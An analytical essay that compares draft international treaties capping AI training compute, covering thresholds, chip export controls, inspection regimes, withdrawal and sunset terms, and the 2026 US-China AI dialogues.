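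Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the drafts written since 2023 and found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty they propose has no fixed cap. National AI safety institutes would choose a threshold and test any model above it at intervals during its development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to halt the work.

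This conditional treaty would stop only the models that look dangerous, so countries would give up less than under a flat ban. But it relies on tests that the British institute has said cannot certify a system as safe. Each institute might also be able to test only its own country's models in depth, in which case China would have to trust American officials' verdicts on American companies, and vice versa.

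Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed of the three drafts. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap and released many of them for anyone to download. The draft would let people keep using these models but not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would do the daily work.

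| | Global cap (2023) | Conditional treaty (March 2025) | Superintelligence agreement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | None; governments halt models that fail a safety review | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Above a threshold still to be chosen | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who changes the threshold | A future agency | AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
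| Chip sales to non-members | No limits | Tracking only | Normally refused |
| Limits on research | None | None | Yes |

The research limits are a response to improving algorithms. The 2025 agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, without monitoring. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, and they would soon be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips.

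The biological weapons treaty allows peaceful research, whereas this ban would apply to general-purpose AI research whatever its aim. Governments would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which makes monitoring them seem manageable. However, they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers, and a project that small would also be the least likely to leak.

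### Closing chip sales to outsiders

Penalties for staying out have the best record of the rules that negotiators can choose. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to everyone else. The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

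The governments that host the main suppliers would have to cooperate, including those of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, but Taiwan could hardly join a treaty that China helped to run. It might instead cooperate through a separate agreement, as it does on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

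The threat would be serious for most countries, since few could make advanced chips themselves, but it would be less believable if carrying it out cost the sellers too much. The draft would also require permission to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the chips in many ordinary electronics. Suppliers would press their governments for exceptions.

A chip embargo would do much less to keep the United States and China themselves in the treaty. China has a growing chip industry, and each country would worry more about the other's AI than about lost trade. As in the ten-state example, neither of two armed rivals gains by joining first, so the treaty should take effect only when both have ratified. Miotti's draft would enter into force after any two ratifications, even if neither the United States nor China had ratified. Requiring both would give each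 country a veto, but a compute treaty would achieve little if either stayed out, so the veto is a smaller drawback than it is in the nuclear test ban, where 44 states have one.

Scher and colleagues add a harsher penalty. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the data centres of any country developing superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. None of the six bans compared earlier authorises anything similar. The threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe when aimed at a nuclear power, because carrying it out could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent.

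### Lowering the cap without ratification

The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten a limit without new ratifications, and the limits in a compute treaty would need to change even faster. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Even amendments would take effect once those two agreed, without a vote by the other members. India or France might well refuse to join on those terms, which would give them much less say than they have in the ozone treaty.

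Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But a fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so either country could weaken the treaty by blocking cuts to the cap. For example, if the technical body halved the cap on 1 March and one of the two governments disagreed, the old cap would return by the end of the month.

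Negotiators could instead write the cuts into the treaty, to take effect unless both countries voted to cancel them. The original ozone treaty handled its last CFC cut similarly. Choosing the schedule would be difficult. Suppose the cap fell to a third of its level each year. If methods improved sixfold a year, developers could still double the effective size of their runs annually. If methods improved by only 1.5 times, the effective size would halve each year, and the treaty would block work that negotiators had meant to allow. Governments that feared being trapped might also insist on a high cap at the start, much as players in the ratchet experiment opened with low contributions.

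### A panel to measure progress

A scientific panel could replace the fixed schedule with measurements. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts run a broad set of tests and revise the cap when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with 4 × 10²³ matches the best score achievable with 10²⁴ a year earlier. The panel would lower the cap to 4 × 10²³. The tests would only have to show how much compute a known level of performance now took, not whether any model was safe.

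The ozone treaty's technology panel got good information partly because a company with a promising substitute wanted the panel to know about it. An AI developer would have the opposite incentive, since revealing a more efficient method would lower its own cap. A panel overseeing AI would therefore need access to developers' work. Scher and colleagues propose giving their technical body the code and data for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the right to test the finished models.

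Governments might accept a scientific panel more readily than a cap on compute. Thirty-three countries contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and the United Nations has committed to creating a scientific panel on AI, as Scholefield and colleagues note. These bodies assess evidence but do not set limits, and governments can shelve such advice, as the whaling commission did with its scientists' catch formula. A compute panel's figure would carry more weight if it took effect automatically unless members overruled it.

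### What members could share

The ozone treaty's fund helped bring in China and India, and Scholefield and colleagues rate benefit-sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for an AI treaty. Miotti's draft commits its parties only to work in good faith on ways to distribute the benefits of safe AI, which is about as vague as the ozone treaty's promise of aid before the fund existed.

Members could not withhold powerful models that anyone can already download, but they could offer the chips and data centres to run them, which might appeal to countries with little computing power. Deciding how much to offer would be harder than under the ozone treaty. An accountant can work out what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but there is no comparable figure for giving up the chance to train a model. The offer would also do little to persuade the United States or China, which have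 the most to give up and would presumably pay for most of it.

### Inspecting the chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how states check three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring the weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest inspection system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Under earlier, weaker systems, inspectors repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites because their rules focused on sites that governments had declared. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably.

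This record is encouraging, but it rests on few attempts, and it would not include violations that nobody discovered. Baker concludes that engineers need to develop ways to check AI chips without exposing the owners' data, and that governments should start with a limited system they can expand, since each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. Baker expects that, with this preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

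The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors have not had to look for ever smaller quantities of plutonium, since the amount in a bomb does not shrink by two-thirds every year.

Scher and colleagues propose giving members 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still let the chips run existing models. Secure controls built into the chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors, but the draft cites an estimate that the controls would take two to five years to develop.

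Finding undeclared chips would be the weak point. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect it to be hard below 100. Enforcing a limit of 16 would therefore depend on sales records, whistleblowers and each country's police.

The draft also has a serious flaw in its challenge inspections, which are modeled on those in the chemical weapons treaty. The whole council must approve each inspection, whereas the chemical treaty's council can only vote to stop one, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Both countries would keep their own intelligence services and receive all the declarations, so either could still accuse the other. But without a right to inspect, the accuser would be in the same position as the American government after the anthrax leak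 at Sverdlovsk.

Inspections could also reveal too much, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in earlier arms control. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a company would have to show its code and data to international staff and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away and allows lighter checks at sensitive facilities such as military data centres. These limits make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so in one of the sensitive facilities.

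### Terms for leaving and for ending

Miotti would let a party leave on six months' notice. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. They found no close precedent for such a clause. A government that left out of fear of a rival would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

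One suggested alternative is a set of switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. This would make it easy to punish either country for leaving the agreement. But it would also give each government a way to cripple the other's economy in a crisis, so this may be the hardest term to accept.

Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, because members might need to respond to a country outside the treaty. If an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre for them, it could finish in about four months, judging by the fastest construction so far. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Past treaties offer little guidance here, because exit terms explain less about which bans lasted than any other feature compared earlier.

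A treaty also needs some way to relax its limits if AI becomes safe to develop. Finke surveyed eight treaties or treaty systems and found no criteria for ending one altogether. He proposes four tests for a condition that would raise a compute cap. The condition should track the real danger (accuracy), leave little doubt about whether it has been met (verifiability), preserve each government's freedom to decide (sovereignty), and have worked in earlier treaties (precedent). Accuracy counts most, followed by sovereignty. The table gives Finke's grades for five of the possible conditions.

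| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be chosen later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

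These are one researcher's judgements, but they show a real conflict between accuracy and ease of verification. Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but it is harder to verify than a date. Finke cites a test of a safeguard against misuse in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people got them within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its cap too early. A condition based on incidents could be manipulated, because someone who wanted the cap to stay could deliberately cause an incident.

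Finke therefore suggests postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

This would avoid a deadlock like the one over whaling, but a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every condition and extension, and the cap would expire. Companies could prepare for that date by stockpiling chips. If methods improved threefold a year, one FLOP at the end of the five years would yield as much capability as 243 did at the start, so the jump in capability when the cap expired could be very large.

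The cap in a compute treaty must keep falling to hold AI capability constant, but it must also be able to rise once AI is safe. Scher and colleagues would have the same two governments decide both questions by consensus. Separating the questions would probably work better. The cap could fall automatically in line with measured gains in efficiency, which would keep the permitted level of capability roughly constant, and raising that level would require a separate decision about safety. Disagreement about safety would then no longer stop the routine cuts, though the question of what counts as safe would remain unsettled.

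### Objections and replies

Having armed rivals is the inherited condition that best explains why states leave bans, and both the United States and China expect military benefits from AI. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as its enemies. If leaders saw even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, they would gain nothing by winning the race. This is a good answer for leaders who believe in the danger. Finke likewise assumes that the signatories would fear advanced AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. A government that doubted the danger would see the cap as the loss of a valuable weapon, and its rival, knowing this, would have reason to distrust it. A treaty signed during a scare could also weaken once the fear faded.

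Another objection is that China might not enforce a cap on its own companies or secret projects. The draft agreements address this with general obligations. Scher and colleagues would require each country to create an agency that could punish illegal research, and other members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The record on ozone is mixed. The Chinese government acted against illegal CFC-11 once foreign scientists had exposed it, but its HFC-23 reports do not match atmospheric measurements. Foreign sensors could detect both problems because the gases drift across borders. A hidden cluster of a few hundred chips would give off no such signal. Scher and colleagues admit that declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines its own search for chips. The same doubt applies to the United States, whose agencies have not stopped chip smuggling.

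The pace of AI is a problem for any treaty that takes years to negotiate. The chemical weapons treaty took about twenty years. The landmine ban took fourteen months but left out the main military powers, and a compute treaty would have to include them. Scher and colleagues propose resolving disputes within days and introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with exchanges of information.

Their draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warn that if a model can do a substantial part of that research, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Models have become much more capable since then, so a treaty written now would probably need those more intrusive controls.

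The last objection is that chips serve hospitals, banks and film studios as well as AI laboratories. The usual reply is that a cap on training leaves most of these uses alone. Scher and colleagues would also allow larger runs for specific purposes, such as medicine and self-driving cars, if the technical body judged them safe. The treaty would then block fewer useful applications, but exemptions attract lobbying. Strawberry growers lobbied for exemptions from the methyl bromide ban, and AI companies have far more money to lobby with.

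### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about a cap. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a second agreement to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The new term could cause trouble in a treaty, because Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" for systems that do not yet exist and that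 their draft would forbid.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

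The military understanding covers how states use AI rather than what they possess, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend. It requires little of either government, since commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector examining a weapon could not tell whether a person would make the decision in a war.

The incident channel is more useful as a first step. Miotti's draft includes a hotline, and Scher and colleagues list one among the measures governments could take before a treaty. The ozone negotiations also began modestly, with an agreement to share research, but the discovery of the ozone hole then gave governments a shared reason to go further. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) see AI as a shared risk for the United States and China but expect competition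 to hinder cooperation. Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and none of the reported agreements would limit the compute either country may use.
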